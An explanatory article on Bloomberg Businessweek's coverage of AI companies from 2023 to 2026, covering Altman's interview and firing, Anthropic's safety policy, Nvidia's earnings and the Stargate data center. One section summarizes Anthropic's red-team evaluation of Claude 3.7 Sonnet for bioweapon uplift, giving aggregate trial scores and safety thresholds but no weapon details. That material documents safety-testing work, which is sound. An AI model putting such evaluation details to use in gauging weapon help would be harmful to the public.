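# Bloomberg Businessweek's reporting on AI companies, the AI economy and the AI safety community

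## The magazine and its AI features

Bloomberg Businessweek is an American business magazine that Bloomberg L.P., the financial data and news company, publishes monthly from New York. Since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, the magazine has covered artificial intelligence largely through long reported features. Their subjects include OpenAI, its rival Anthropic, the chipmaker Nvidia and the effects of AI on work. In March 2023 the magazine published reporter Ellen Huet's investigation of alleged sexual misconduct among people who fear that AI could destroy humanity.

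Some of these stories rely on interviews with chief executives, others on figures, documents and visits to building sites, and Huet's on the accounts of people who said they had suffered or witnessed abuse. What a reader can safely conclude from a story depends on this evidence, but also on who writes for the magazine, how long the work takes, and how its editors have responded when the people they wrote about said a story was false.

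### From weekly to monthly

McGraw-Hill, a New York publisher, launched *The Business Week* in September 1929, a few weeks before the stock market crash. It began as a magazine for managers and sought a wider readership in the 1970s. By 1975 it carried more advertising pages a year than any other magazine in the United States. The recession of the late 2000s had cut its advertising revenue by a third by the start of 2009, and the magazine was reportedly losing $60 million a year when Bloomberg L.P. bought it that autumn. Press reports put the price at $2 million to $5 million plus the magazine's liabilities. Under Bloomberg the losses shrank to about $30 million a year by 2014. In 2016 the company laid off nearly 30 journalists and announced a redesign.

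Brad Stone, a technology reporter who had written for Businessweek in the early 2010s, succeeded Joel Weber as editor in January 2024. The magazine went from weekly to biweekly at the same time, and to monthly that June. The first monthly issue was July 2024, according to Bloomberg Media's *Bloomberg Businessweek Relaunches with Debut Monthly Print Edition, Enhanced Digital Experience* (2024). The company considered changing the name but kept it. The magazine was therefore still a weekly when it published Huet's investigation, but it has printed all its AI coverage since the summer of 2024 in monthly issues.

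Stone was still the magazine's editor in 2026. *Bloomberg Businessweek hires Beam as senior writer* (Roush, 2026) reproduces a staff memo that he sent as editor in chief in April, and the July 2026 issue lists him as editor and as co-reporter of its cover story on the drugmaker Eli Lilly.

### Features, news and video

Bloomberg employs about 2,900 journalists and analysts, who mostly produce news for people who trade or manage money. Businessweek has only a few writers of its own. Stone told Nieman Lab, a Harvard site about journalism, that the magazine draws most of its stories from the wider newsroom (*Bloomberg Businessweek's editor believes print remains the ultimate "distraction-free news product"*, 2024). So the same reporter often writes both Bloomberg news stories and Businessweek features, and may cover a company week by week and then spend much longer on a single article about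 it. That reporter already knows the company well, and will also need its cooperation again the following week.

The two differ in form. Stone told Nieman Lab that a long story needs "a powerful narrative with well-drawn characters and surprises" to justify its length. A rule like that affects which AI stories get told at length. A company with a talkative founder and a history of quarrels fits it better than a new training method or a slow change in how often models make mistakes, however important those are.

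Stone's model case was the first monthly cover story, built around an exclusive interview with Bernard Arnault, the head of the luxury group LVMH. This is access reporting, which depends on interviews or visits granted by the person or company described. It need not be flattering. In the same conversation, Stone recalled that Silicon Valley journalism had once been "more of a hero story" and said that technology companies now deserve close and somewhat skeptical scrutiny. But the subject still decides when to grant access and how much to show, even to a skeptical writer.

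Businessweek's editors also have a commercial reason to prefer famous names. Bloomberg's editor-in-chief, John Micklethwait, asked the newsroom to treat turning readers into paying subscribers as its "North Star", and Businessweek does this better than most sections of the site. Stone said the magazine studies its subscription numbers closely and also runs stories that it doesn't expect to sell subscriptions. It would be hard to show that the numbers have influenced any particular AI story.

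Besides features, Bloomberg Media listed under the Businessweek name a daily radio show and podcast, live events, a daily newsletter and short documentaries, some of which retell stories from the magazine. A remark "in Businessweek" may therefore be one that a reporter checked over several weeks or one that a guest made on air that afternoon. In a video interview, the viewer hears the question and the whole answer, but usually hears nobody else. A feature writer can put an executive's claim next to a former colleague's memory or a company filing, but the reader has to trust the writer's choice of quotations. The features are behind a paywall and the newsletter isn't, so many people know a feature only through an excerpt.

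### A monthly magazine on a fast subject

When Businessweek was a weekly, it could finish an issue on a Wednesday and deliver it to subscribers on Friday. A monthly takes longer to print and distribute, and readers may keep it on a table for weeks. Its stories must therefore be "a little more evergreen" and less tied to the news, Stone told Nieman Lab. In Bloomberg Media's *Brad Stone Named Editor of Bloomberg Businessweek* (2024), he had called the magazine "our counter-programming" to news cycles measured in minutes.

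AI is an awkward subject for a monthly magazine because it changes quickly. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and analysts were startled that a company with so much less capital than its American rivals had made such a good model. Businessweek's cover story on DeepSeek and its founder, Liang Wenfeng, did not run until the June issue. Stone (2025), previewing that issue in the magazine's newsletter, wrote that all of it was about the "accelerating pace of change".

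The delay matters less than it might seem, because only the print edition is monthly. Businessweek publishes online every day and aims for three long stories a week there, and Stone acknowledged that most readers read it on a screen. He also said that the move to a monthly had hardly changed the features, though his staff had to rethink the short items at the front of the magazine. Features are slowed mainly by the time they take to report and edit, as they were when the magazine was a weekly.

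It is best to date a story by when it went online, because the month on the cover runs ahead of the calendar. The July 2024 issue, for example, was online on June 25. It also helps to know which details go out of date quickly. A company's valuation, its headcount and the standing of its best model can all be wrong within a few months, while an account of why a founder left a previous employer will be as reliable in three years as it was when published. Economic statistics fall in between, because they are already old when they appear. The May 2026 issue, which dealt with the poor job market for new graduates, used unemployment figures from the end of 2025.

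### The main AI stories, 2023 to 2026

Dates are those of the print issues. "Cover story" here means the feature shown on the front.

- **March 13, 2023.** Ellen Huet, "Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse", the investigation of alleged abuse.
- **June 2023.** An issue on the question "Can AI Save Silicon Valley?"
- **February 2025.** "OpenAI's Chief Opens Up", Josh Tyrangiel's interview with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, in the February 2025 issue.
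- **June 2025.** An issue mostly about AI. The cover story was "DeepSeek's 'Tech Madman' Founder Is Threatening US Dominance in AI Race". Shirin Ghaffary's profile of Anthropic ran inside, as did features on Microsoft under Satya Nadella and on the first data center of Stargate, the building program of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank. A further piece, "How AI Has Already Changed My Job", collected workers' own accounts.
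- **May 2026.** The issue on young people's job prospects, with AI as one suspected cause of the trouble.
- **June 2026.** "The AI Issue", with an article on Andy Jassy's plans for Amazon and others on Meta's data center project in rural Louisiana, the restart of a nuclear plant for Microsoft, and the AI companies' coming share sales.

The subjects shifted over these three years. In 2023 Huet wrote about people and what they believed. The 2025 issues were about companies and the executives who run them. By 2026 much of the focus had moved to physical things and money. The contents page of the June 2026 issue lists articles on subsea cables, data centers in orbit and the world's need for billions more ball bearings. None of the headlines in that issue's AI section mentions the risk of an AI catastrophe. Headlines are thin evidence of what the articles contain, but they suggest what the editors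 thought was newsworthy. The next month's issue had Eli Lilly on the cover and a short item on whether robots should have legs.

### AI safety, rationalists and effective altruism

Huet's feature concerns three overlapping groups that most readers of a business magazine had no reason to know.

AI safety is research and advocacy meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. Huet (2023), in *Silicon Valley's Obsession with the AI Apocalypse*, described it as a field that people in the San Francisco Bay Area began to sketch out after years of online discussion. Some people in the field belong to neither of the other two groups.

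The rationalists are a community that formed around the internet forum LessWrong and tries to reason without bias, even when the conclusions are frightening. Its best-known writer, Eliezer Yudkowsky, has argued since the early 2000s that hostile AI could destroy humanity within decades. Many people found the community through his novel-length fan fiction *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality*, in which Harry tests spells by experiment. Huet's feature opens with Sonia Joseph, who read it four times as a teenager.

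Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to work out how to do the most good. One part of it prioritizes the risks of AI, while others work on problems such as global poverty. The public learned of it mainly through Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire whose fortune collapsed in 2022.

Huet called the rationalists and effective altruists "distinct but overlapping". An accusation against one rationalist is not by itself evidence about AI safety researchers as a group, even though a person can be both.

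### "The Big Hack"

The magazine's best-known dispute over sourcing concerns "The Big Hack", an article about hardware tampering, not AI, by Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley, published on October 4, 2018. It reported that China had got into the systems of dozens of companies, including Apple and Amazon, by having a tiny chip added during manufacturing to server motherboards (the main circuit boards) sold by Supermicro, an American company. If the claim was right, buyers had installed the spying equipment themselves, at a level below any security software they ran. The article cited 17 people as confirming parts of the story but named none of them.

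Apple, Amazon and Supermicro issued denials by two o'clock that afternoon, and Bloomberg reported them. Within a week the US Department of Homeland Security said it saw no reason to question the denials. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, and the US National Security Agency also sided with the companies. Bloomberg stood by its reporting, and five days after the first article it published another, about Supermicro hardware at a major American telecommunications company.

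Some of the denials carry more weight than others. A company whose servers gave a foreign spy service access has an obvious motive to deny it, and Supermicro's whole business was at stake. The agencies had less to lose commercially, though they might have wanted to protect an investigation. Their seeing no reason to doubt the companies' statements also doesn't mean they had inspected the servers. Still, several organizations in two countries that were in a position to know rejected the story, and no government agency publicly supported it.

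Engineers also raised objections. Pingwest, a media company based in Beijing, identified the part pictured in the article as a balun, a common component that passes signals between two kinds of circuit. It argued that the part was too small to store the instructions an attack would need. That is a good argument if the sources had that part in mind. If the picture was only an illustration, it was badly chosen, but the argument doesn't weaken the allegation.

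Robertson and Riley did not produce a doctored motherboard for independent engineers to examine, though a single specimen would have done much to settle the matter. Readers had to weigh 17 anonymous sources against companies and agencies speaking on the record, and on that balance the central claim remains unproven. The number of sources is weaker evidence than it seems, because an outsider cannot tell how many of the 17 had seen a chip and how many had heard about it from someone else. In 2021 Bloomberg published a follow-up article on Supermicro and stood by its allegations.

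## Interviews and profiles: OpenAI and Anthropic

Robertson and Riley named none of their 17 sources. In two Businessweek pieces from 2025, the main source is named and is also the subject of the story: Josh Tyrangiel's interview with Sam Altman of OpenAI, and Shirin Ghaffary's profile of Anthropic and its chief executive, Dario Amodei. Readers can't tell from these pieces what the two men left out, but they can now compare much of what the men said with company documents, testimony and later decisions.

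### The Altman interview

The February 2025 cover story went online on January 5 under the title "Sam Altman on ChatGPT's First Two Years, Elon Musk and AI Under Trump". Tyrangiel, who edited the magazine from 2009 to 2015, explained in a newsletter from Bloomberg Businessweek (2025) that Altman's staff had approached him because Altman wanted to set the record straight on some things. This was a year after OpenAI's board had fired Altman. Tyrangiel then spent two consecutive days with Altman in San Francisco.

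OpenAI chose the interviewer, the moment and part of the agenda. The questions weren't necessarily soft, and Tyrangiel was open about the arrangement. He also recalled that before an earlier television special with Oprah Winfrey, Altman had asked who the audience was and then tailored his answers to them. For Bloomberg's readers, Altman "recalibrated his level of discussion". Tyrangiel admired this as a skill, but it also means the interview shows what Altman thought suitable for a business audience.

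OpenAI's founders set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people across most tasks. Altman said that in 2014 this aim was so far from the mainstream that "people were afraid to talk to me" (Dyos, 2025, *Sam Altman says he ‘stalked’ his OpenAI cofounder to convince him*). People kept recommending Ilya Sutskever, who had helped create AlexNet, a breakthrough program for recognizing images. Altman says he "stalked" him at a conference and pitched him in a hallway, and the two arranged a dinner. Sutskever became OpenAI's chief scientist.

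The goal's unpopularity seems to have helped. In a separate interview transcribed by The Singju Post, Altman said 99% of the world thought the founders were crazy, but the other 1% included many smart people who had nowhere else to go. The two accounts are consistent, but both come from Altman, so their agreement is weak corroboration.

Altman said he overruled colleagues who told him ChatGPT wasn't ready to launch, according to the passages quoted by Keegan (2025) in *Altman: Artificial general intelligence will arrive during Trump's time*. Tyrangiel described the next few days on a podcast from Bloomberg (2025). Usage fell every night, but each day's peak and each night's trough were higher than the last. After about a week, Altman told his staff that they had failed to understand what they had.

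Outsiders could not have reconstructed that week. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, has added that the board "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (quoted in Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). In Altman's account, he saw what his cautious staff could not. Toner's remark is compatible with that account, but it suggests that he didn't tell the board, whose job was to oversee him.

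### The firing

In November 2023 four of the six members of OpenAI's board, including Sutskever, voted to remove Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. Many employees threatened to quit, and the company rehired him within days. Altman told Tyrangiel that the board had asked him back almost at once and then announced Emmett Shear, the former head of the streaming site Twitch, as his replacement. In a passage quoted by Quartz, he called this "real deception". He also said that he returned to "a complete mess".

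He was still generous about the former directors' motives, saying they were sincerely afraid of AGI going wrong and may have thought that it was close and that OpenAI was being irresponsible with it. Tyrangiel offered a similar theory on the Bloomberg podcast: the directors were purists who would rather let the company die than give up a strict nonprofit standard. In both explanations, the firing was a disagreement about principle, but the board's stated complaint was about Altman's honesty.

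Later evidence fits the board's complaint better. *OpenAI: The Battle of the Board*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reports Sutskever's testimony that he had been looking to replace Altman for a year. Mowshowitz concluded that the fight was mostly about ordinary business issues, not safety. He already thought Altman had a severe problem with lying, which may have influenced that conclusion. But the account of the year comes from Sutskever, and it is hard to reconcile with a board suddenly alarmed by a technical advance.

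The fullest check on Altman's account came in April 2026, when Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz published a 16,000-word investigation in the New Yorker, "Sam Altman May Control Our Future—Can He Be Trusted?" They discussed it with Klonick in the podcast *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (2026). Techzine's *OpenAI CEO under fire* reported that they had interviewed more than 100 people and obtained about seventy pages of Slack messages and personnel documents that Sutskever had compiled for the board. Tech Brew reported that they also had more than 200 pages of notes that Amodei took while he worked at OpenAI. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) quoted their description of the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations".

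Neither Sutskever nor Amodei was neutral. Sutskever was arguing for Altman's dismissal, and Amodei now runs OpenAI's main rival. But Amodei took his notes before he had a rival company to promote, and neither man was writing for a magazine. The papers are good evidence that senior colleagues distrusted Altman well before the public knew of any quarrel. They are weaker evidence on any single alleged deception, because they give only one side of the conversation.

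Altman conceded part of his critics' case to Tyrangiel. He said that he had tried to get some directors off the board over what he saw as conflicts of interest or other bad behavior, and that they had disliked how he went about it. "Lesson learned on that," he added, in a passage Futurism quoted. This admission deserves more weight than his denials because he gained nothing by it. When Tyrangiel suggested he had been "sneaky", Altman told him to ask any current board member. Only one of the directors who had voted to fire him, Adam D'Angelo, was still on the board, so most of the people he was citing had joined after his critics left.

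### Musk and the date of AGI

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, later started a competing lab, xAI, and by January 2025 was suing OpenAI while advising President-elect Trump. Altman told Tyrangiel that he expected plenty of bad behavior from Musk but didn't think Musk would use political power against a competitor. *Sam Altman says Elon Musk won’t abuse his political power* (Hetzner, 2025) quotes him as adding that this "may turn out to be proven wrong". Altman also said he had seen none of Musk's famous blowups until the falling-out that led to Musk's departure.

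Altman had a reason to be tactful. Tyrangiel said on the Bloomberg podcast that anyone competing with Musk would do well to praise Trump and create friction between the two men, though he declined to judge whether Altman was sincere. Altman had given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund and explained, "I support any president." Keegan pointed out that Altman had not donated to Joe Biden's.

Altman said AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. The forecast is still open, but it is hard to score because Altman said he had no precise definition of AGI. As an example, he said that if a company could hire an AI as a remote employee and get a great software engineer, many people would call that "AGI-ish".

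Later in 2025 he told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no models able to do things that people cannot (Fortune, 2025). This date is later than the one he gave Businessweek, but he was also describing a more advanced capability, so he had not clearly backed away from his earlier prediction.

Tyrangiel also asked Altman about misuse, including the danger of someone using a model to develop bioweapons. Altman said the risks were real and that the only proper way to deal with them was "to ship product and learn". Ghaffary's profile of Anthropic begins with its chief executive holding back a product when faced with the same risk.

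### A warning days before release

The profile went online on May 19, 2025, and Bloomberg Law titled it *Anthropic Racks Up Billions in Sales as ‘Ethical’ AI Alternative* (2025). Bloomberg Businessweek's account opens with Amodei getting a Slack message in mid-February. Senior members of his safety team are worried that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, only days from release, could help someone create bioweapons if it goes out without the right safeguards. Competitors are rushing out models, and Amodei is closing an investment round that values Anthropic at more than $60 billion.

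The company's "frontier red team", which tests new models for dangerous abilities, was at a security conference in Santa Cruz, California. Its members ran tests in a hotel room with experts from Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, while Amodei joined by video. They offered to work through the night and finish within 72 hours to stay on schedule. Amodei recalled telling them, "If you do that, you will not do a good job", and he told them to take the time to test more rigorously. After almost a week they decided that the model was less dangerous than they had feared, and Anthropic released it after a slight delay that Amodei called "painful".

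The decision mattered because of the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's voluntary rules for handling dangerous capabilities. At AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), a model might give some instructions for making a biological weapon, but nothing reliably useful or more detailed than a search engine would find. At ASL-3, it could significantly help a person with basic technical training to make or use one. Anthropic would then have to strengthen its safeguards and, until it did, weaken the model, block certain answers or withhold the model from release.

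Ghaffary gives several reasons why the next such decision might be harder. Investors had put $14 billion into Anthropic. Its annualized revenue was $2 billion, double the figure four months earlier, and Amodei thought that training a single leading model might eventually cost $100 billion. "You can't really fight the market head-on," he told her. His answer is a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that a careful company can compete and the others copy it. Ghaffary also reports the suspicion that warnings about AI serve to make the products sound more powerful.

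Safety and sales don't always conflict. Peter Zaffino, the head of the insurer AIG, told Ghaffary that he had chosen Anthropic partly for its focus on trustworthiness. A reputation for caution brings in customers, so a short delay hurts the business less than it seems to. The February episode is evidence that Amodei would sacrifice something for safety, but the delay was about a week, and he never had to decide whether to give up a finished model.

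Nearly all of the scene comes from Amodei, including the red team's offer to go without sleep, as he recalls it. Ghaffary quotes nobody else who was on the call. She also quotes by name, among others, his sister, two other co-founders, two investors and a customer. The clearest named doubter is the writer Matthew Yglesias, whom Amodei has consulted on his own writing. Yglesias said the company was acting in good faith but that "If you're racing, it's hard to be safe".

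### What Anthropic's tests found

Anthropic's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet System Card*, a technical document released with the model three months before the profile, supports the main outline of the story. The first tests "revealed complex patterns in model capabilities", so the red team and the internal group that reviews its work went through several extra rounds of criticism. They also consulted outside experts on the final results. Amodei and the company's Responsible Scaling Officer then settled on ASL-2. The card's account of this process doesn't include the Slack warning, the hotel room or the delay, so the profile is the only source for those details.

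The card gives the numbers missing from the profile. In the most direct test, volunteers had 12 hours over two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only basic internet resources, and others also had a version of Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consultancy Deloitte scored the plans.

| Participants | Average score without Claude | Average score with Claude |
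|---|---|---|
| Recruited through the company Sepal | 24% | 50% |
| Anthropic employees | 27% | 57% |

Claude therefore raised the scores by a factor of about 2.1. Anthropic had estimated that a factor of up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant danger. It had also decided in advance that an average score of 80% would be a sign of ASL-3. One employee scored 91%, but no participant produced a convincing plan without critical mistakes.

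On a set of virology tasks, however, the model scored 69.7%. Anthropic would have ruled out ASL-3 below 50% and ruled it in above 80%. The company also didn't repeat the volunteer trials on the final version of the model, but it checked that this version's automated scores fell within the range of the earlier versions. Ghaffary's summary, that the model wasn't as powerful as the staff had feared, is fair, but it makes the results sound more conclusive than they were. Anthropic saw "a substantial probability" that its next model would need ASL-3 safeguards.

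Three days after the profile appeared, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 with those safeguards switched on. The new model did clearly better than 3.7 Sonnet on some of the weapons-related tests. Anthropic had not determined that the model had crossed the ASL-3 threshold but could no longer rule it out, so it added the safeguards as a precaution. The company could set aside the worry that staff raised with Amodei in February for 3.7 Sonnet, but not for Opus 4. The card is Anthropic's account of its own decision, so it can show that the company was consistent but can't replace an outside inspection.

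### The pause commitment

Under the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. Ghaffary noted that Anthropic had hired researchers who had criticized OpenAI for drifting from its safety commitments, and she presumed they would speak up if Anthropic tried to sidestep its own.

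In February 2026, a year after the Santa Cruz tests, the company rewrote the promise. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says of the latter measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic's reasoning is that if one developer stopped while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. According to Semafor, an executive similarly told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

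The argument has some force. Anthropic also kept its existing ASL-3 protections and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months. But competitors were already moving ahead quickly when Anthropic first made the pledge in 2023, and the company acknowledged that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen". A promise to stop is most useful when stopping would hurt the company that made it. Amodei's remark about not fighting the market was a better guide to Anthropic's policy than the story about the hotel room.

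### What access shows

Ghaffary accurately reported what Amodei told her in 2025 about leaving OpenAI, but he had chosen not to tell her the most important part yet. She found him vague on the subject. He spoke of a gradual realization and of wanting "to work with people we trusted". Farrow and Marantz later quoted him far more bluntly as saying, in Techzine's summary, "The problem with OpenAI is Sam himself". By June 2026 he was nearly as direct on camera. In *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*, a Bloomberg video interview by Emily Chang and not a Businessweek feature, he said that disagreements over safety were not enough to make someone leave, but that it was very hard to stay "when you feel that they're not honest".

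Comparing several magazines doesn't fully solve this, because they may depend on the same permission. Harry Booth, who co-wrote a 2026 TIME cover story on Anthropic, spent three days at its headquarters. In *Behind my first TIME cover*, he thanked a company employee for "a willingness to provide deep access". He and his co-author also spoke to Defense Department officials about the company's dispute with the Pentagon. Sources with opposing interests are a better check on a company's account than another visit to its office.

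Still, reporters with access can get powerful people to make public claims that readers can hold them to. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could be writing almost all computer code within a year. He complained to Ghaffary that people had taken the remark out of context, since humans would still decide what to build. In October he said that AI touched "70, 80, 90% of code" at Anthropic, a figure that Fortune (2025) called far looser than his forecast. AI can touch code without writing all of it. He was roughly right about Anthropic but had no comparable evidence for the rest of the software industry.

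Ghaffary also obtained a forecast from an internal memo, in which Amodei put a 70% chance on AI doing most of Anthropic's key technical tasks before the end of 2025, which would double the company's speed. The October figure fits the part about coding but doesn't show whether the company had become twice as fast.

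## Figures, documents and visits: Nvidia, data centers and jobs

Outsiders couldn't check Amodei's figure for AI-written code because only Anthropic had the data. Claims about Nvidia, which designs the chips that run many of the leading AI models, are easier to check because, as a public company, it must report its sales every three months. It has published seven quarterly reports since March 2025, when Businessweek ran a long feature about the company's prospects.

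### Could the boom last?

Bloomberg Businessweek's *Nvidia Looks Past DeepSeek and Tariffs for AI's Next Chapter* (2025) examines whether demand for AI chips would hold up, and what Jensen Huang, Nvidia's co-founder and chief executive, could do before it weakened. Companies that sell technology infrastructure have often gone from boom to bust as their products became interchangeable. Competitors were trying to undercut Nvidia on price, and its biggest customers were designing their own chips. Most of Nvidia's chips came from Taiwan, which exposed it to President Trump's tariffs. National security rules also limited its sales to China, the world's largest chip market.

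Investors had also begun to worry that good AI might need far fewer chips, because DeepSeek said it had trained its R1 model for a fraction of what American rivals spent. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a single day, the largest such loss for any company. In February Huang told investors that models like R1 could increase the total amount of AI computing, and so the need for Nvidia's chips, but the share price still fell.

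According to the feature's figures, sales to data centers, a fair proxy for Nvidia's AI business, grew from less than 5% of revenue in 2014 to almost 80%, passing half in 2023. Huang was looking for new customers in health care, logistics, manufacturing and robotics.

Nvidia's history is a mixed precedent for that plan. Its graphics processing units (GPUs) split a task into many small pieces and process them simultaneously. At first, nearly all of those tasks were video game graphics. In 2006 Nvidia released CUDA, a programming language that let developers use the chips for other things, though games remained the main business for years. The company pitched the chips for oil exploration and weather prediction, which was a lucrative but very small business. Then researchers in deep learning, an unfashionable branch of computer science, discovered on their own that GPUs suited their work. Huang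 saw the opportunity early and pursued it, but he had not picked that market in advance, as he was trying to do with several markets in 2025.

Nvidia declined to make Huang available for the article. Businessweek relied on his public remarks, interviews with his executives and business partners, and a party he gave in January for about 400 health-care and technology executives at San Francisco's Fairmont hotel. There he teased the head of Illumina, a gene-sequencing company, for being bald, then praised the company for adopting Nvidia's chips. He also teased a Mayo Clinic executive for giving up zoology to become a lawyer, boasted that Nvidia was helping the clinic create AI that could offer diagnoses, and suggested that other guests might want something similar.

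The scene is decent evidence of what Huang wanted to sell, because he was talking to possible customers rather than an interviewer. It doesn't show whether the diagnostic tool worked or whether hospitals would ever buy enough chips to matter to a company of Nvidia's size. Aaron Jacobson, a venture capitalist who sometimes invests alongside Nvidia, told the magazine that the industry needed "real applications for AI".

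### What happened to Nvidia

In the last full fiscal year before the feature, Nvidia had record revenue of $130.5 billion, as McKenna reported in *Jensen Huang hails DeepSeek, touts ‘extraordinary’ Blackwell demand after Nvidia crushes earnings* (2025). In the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026, its revenue was $115.8 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nvidia had reported $57.0 billion for the same quarter a year earlier. It forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter, roughly as much as it made in that entire record year.

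Anyone who sold Nvidia shares because of DeepSeek misjudged the next 20 months. Huang's argument that cheaper models would increase demand fits the results, but revenue alone can't show that cheaper models were the cause. Demand might have risen even faster if models had needed as much computing as investors once assumed.

The worry about China had more substance. Nvidia's $130 billion forecast assumes no revenue from selling data center computing chips there, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026), a summary of the company's filing. Nvidia was growing quickly while expecting almost no revenue from China, a market whose loss had looked especially threatening in 2025.

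Competition has done little visible damage to Nvidia so far. A price war would tend to lower the company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the cost of making its products, but the margin was 74.8%, slightly higher than a year earlier. Nvidia expected 71% to 72% in the next quarter, though a drop that small could have causes other than competition.

The search for new markets is the hardest to assess. Data centers now bring in about 93% of revenue, so Nvidia depends on them even more than before. The largest cloud companies accounted for $60.1 billion of data center revenue and all other customers for $47.5 billion, and sales to the second group had almost tripled in a year. That group includes both industrial companies and specialist AI cloud firms, which rent computing power to AI developers. Its growth looks like the wider customer base Huang wanted, but the total doesn't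 show how much hospitals or factories bought.

Nvidia's revenue is also not a fully independent measure of demand. Fortune's *Nvidia looked invincible. Now it’s showing cracks* pointed out that Nvidia helps fund some of its own buyers, including OpenAI and the cloud company CoreWeave. If Nvidia puts money into a customer that then buys its chips, the sale is real, but Nvidia's funding created part of the demand. Its commitments to suppliers had also grown from $279 billion to $390 billion, so a sudden fall in orders would hurt Nvidia more.

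In March 2026, Huang said he expected $1 trillion in business by the end of 2027, and Fortune (2026) was still asking how long the boom could last. A year earlier he had expected $500 billion through 2026. Both forecasts start in 2025 and the new one covers an extra year, so the higher figure does not mean that demand had doubled. Businessweek's claim that the boom won't last forever gave no date, so no number of good quarters can refute it, and the feature is more useful as a list of things to watch than as a forecast.

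Huang resigned in November 2026, after the record quarter had ended, and the chief financial officer, Colette Kress, became interim chief executive. Xinhua's report of the results gives her that title, but it was out of date within a week, because Nvidia announced on November 23 that its board had reinstated Huang. He testified to the Senate Banking Committee as chief executive on December 3, and said in the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that no company could stop chip smuggling to China on its own. The feature had treated the restrictions on China mainly as a threat to sales, but by then Nvidia also had to show that it was enforcing them.

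### A visit to Abilene

Much of the money that reaches Nvidia first passes through data center projects. *Inside the First Stargate AI Data Center* (Ghaffary, Ford and Chang, 2025) described one in Abilene, a Texas city of 129,000 people. Abilene was the first site of Stargate, the national building program on which OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had promised to spend up to $500 billion.

The reporters visited the site in March 2025. Two of the eight planned buildings were standing, and thousands of people were working day and night on the others. Inside, tubes that would carry cooling liquid hung from the ceilings of half-lit hallways. Chase Lochmiller, who heads Crusoe, the startup developing the site, gave a tour by buggy. He expected Crusoe's costs to reach about $12 billion, not counting billions more for Nvidia chips.

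A visit like this depends on the developer's permission, as an interview does, but a half-finished building is harder to stage than an anecdote. Elon Musk had called Stargate "fake", and the construction was good evidence that he was wrong about this site, but much weaker evidence that the other $488 billion was real. Ghaffary and colleagues had to rely on a person familiar with the agreement for details of the initial funding. That person said that OpenAI and SoftBank would each put in $19 billion, and Oracle and the Abu Dhabi investor MGX $7 billion each, for a total of $52 billion, or about a tenth of the $500 billion announced. The companies declined to comment on these figures. SoftBank's chief, Masayoshi Son, said they didn't need $500 billion in one day and would raise money for each project separately.

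The article also gives skeptics' reasons. More efficient models might reduce the need for computing, and Amazon and Microsoft had pulled back on some data center plans. Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, had suggested that the industry might be in a construction bubble. Stargate did not yet have a chief executive or board.

Later events resolved the narrower doubts. In September 2025 the companies invited reporters to tour the Abilene complex, which was half built and already operating, according to Oreskovic (2025). BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI and Oracle show off Stargate AI data centre in Texas* (2025) reported that the partners named five more sites the same day. Those sites were still only plans, and the May article had already described plans for at least ten.

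For the people of Abilene, the most important figure is probably the 357 full-time jobs Crusoe promised officials once construction ends, slightly more than at an average Walmart Supercenter. Construction costs come to about $34 million per permanent job, excluding the chips. The article says the city and county had granted "significant" tax breaks but doesn't give the amount, so a reader can't calculate what each job cost the public. Residents may not have gotten most of the temporary work either, since Lochmiller said the local labor force was too small and Crusoe flew in workers from around the country.

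Mayor Weldon Hurt expected the newcomers to help restaurants and homebuilders. Others worried about electricity, because six people in the county had died as a result of the 2021 Texas blackouts. Crusoe was building a gas plant on the site to supplement the local supply.

Abilene's officials wanted the project, but many other communities have been less welcoming. In November 2026, voters opposed data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, according to J.P. Morgan figures that Cameron quoted in *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt* (2026). Places that hold such votes probably already had a dispute, so they aren't typical either.

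### Layoffs and construction jobs

Goldman Sachs economists counted 208,000 layoffs that American companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, Lichtenberg reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). They also estimated that U.S. construction employment tied to data centers had grown by 319,000 more since 2022 than the general trend in construction would imply.

Subtracting one number from the other would be a mistake. The layoff figure includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI. It leaves out vacancies that were never advertised and teams that shrank as people left. The construction figure is an estimate of growth above a trend. Those jobs end when construction finishes, and some of the builders would have found other work without the demand for data centers.

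| Figure | What it includes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| 208,000 layoffs | Announced cuts that employers blamed on AI | Hiring freezes, attrition, cuts explained in other ways |
| 319,000 construction jobs | Growth above the usual trend in work tied to data centers | How long the jobs last and what the workers would have done otherwise |

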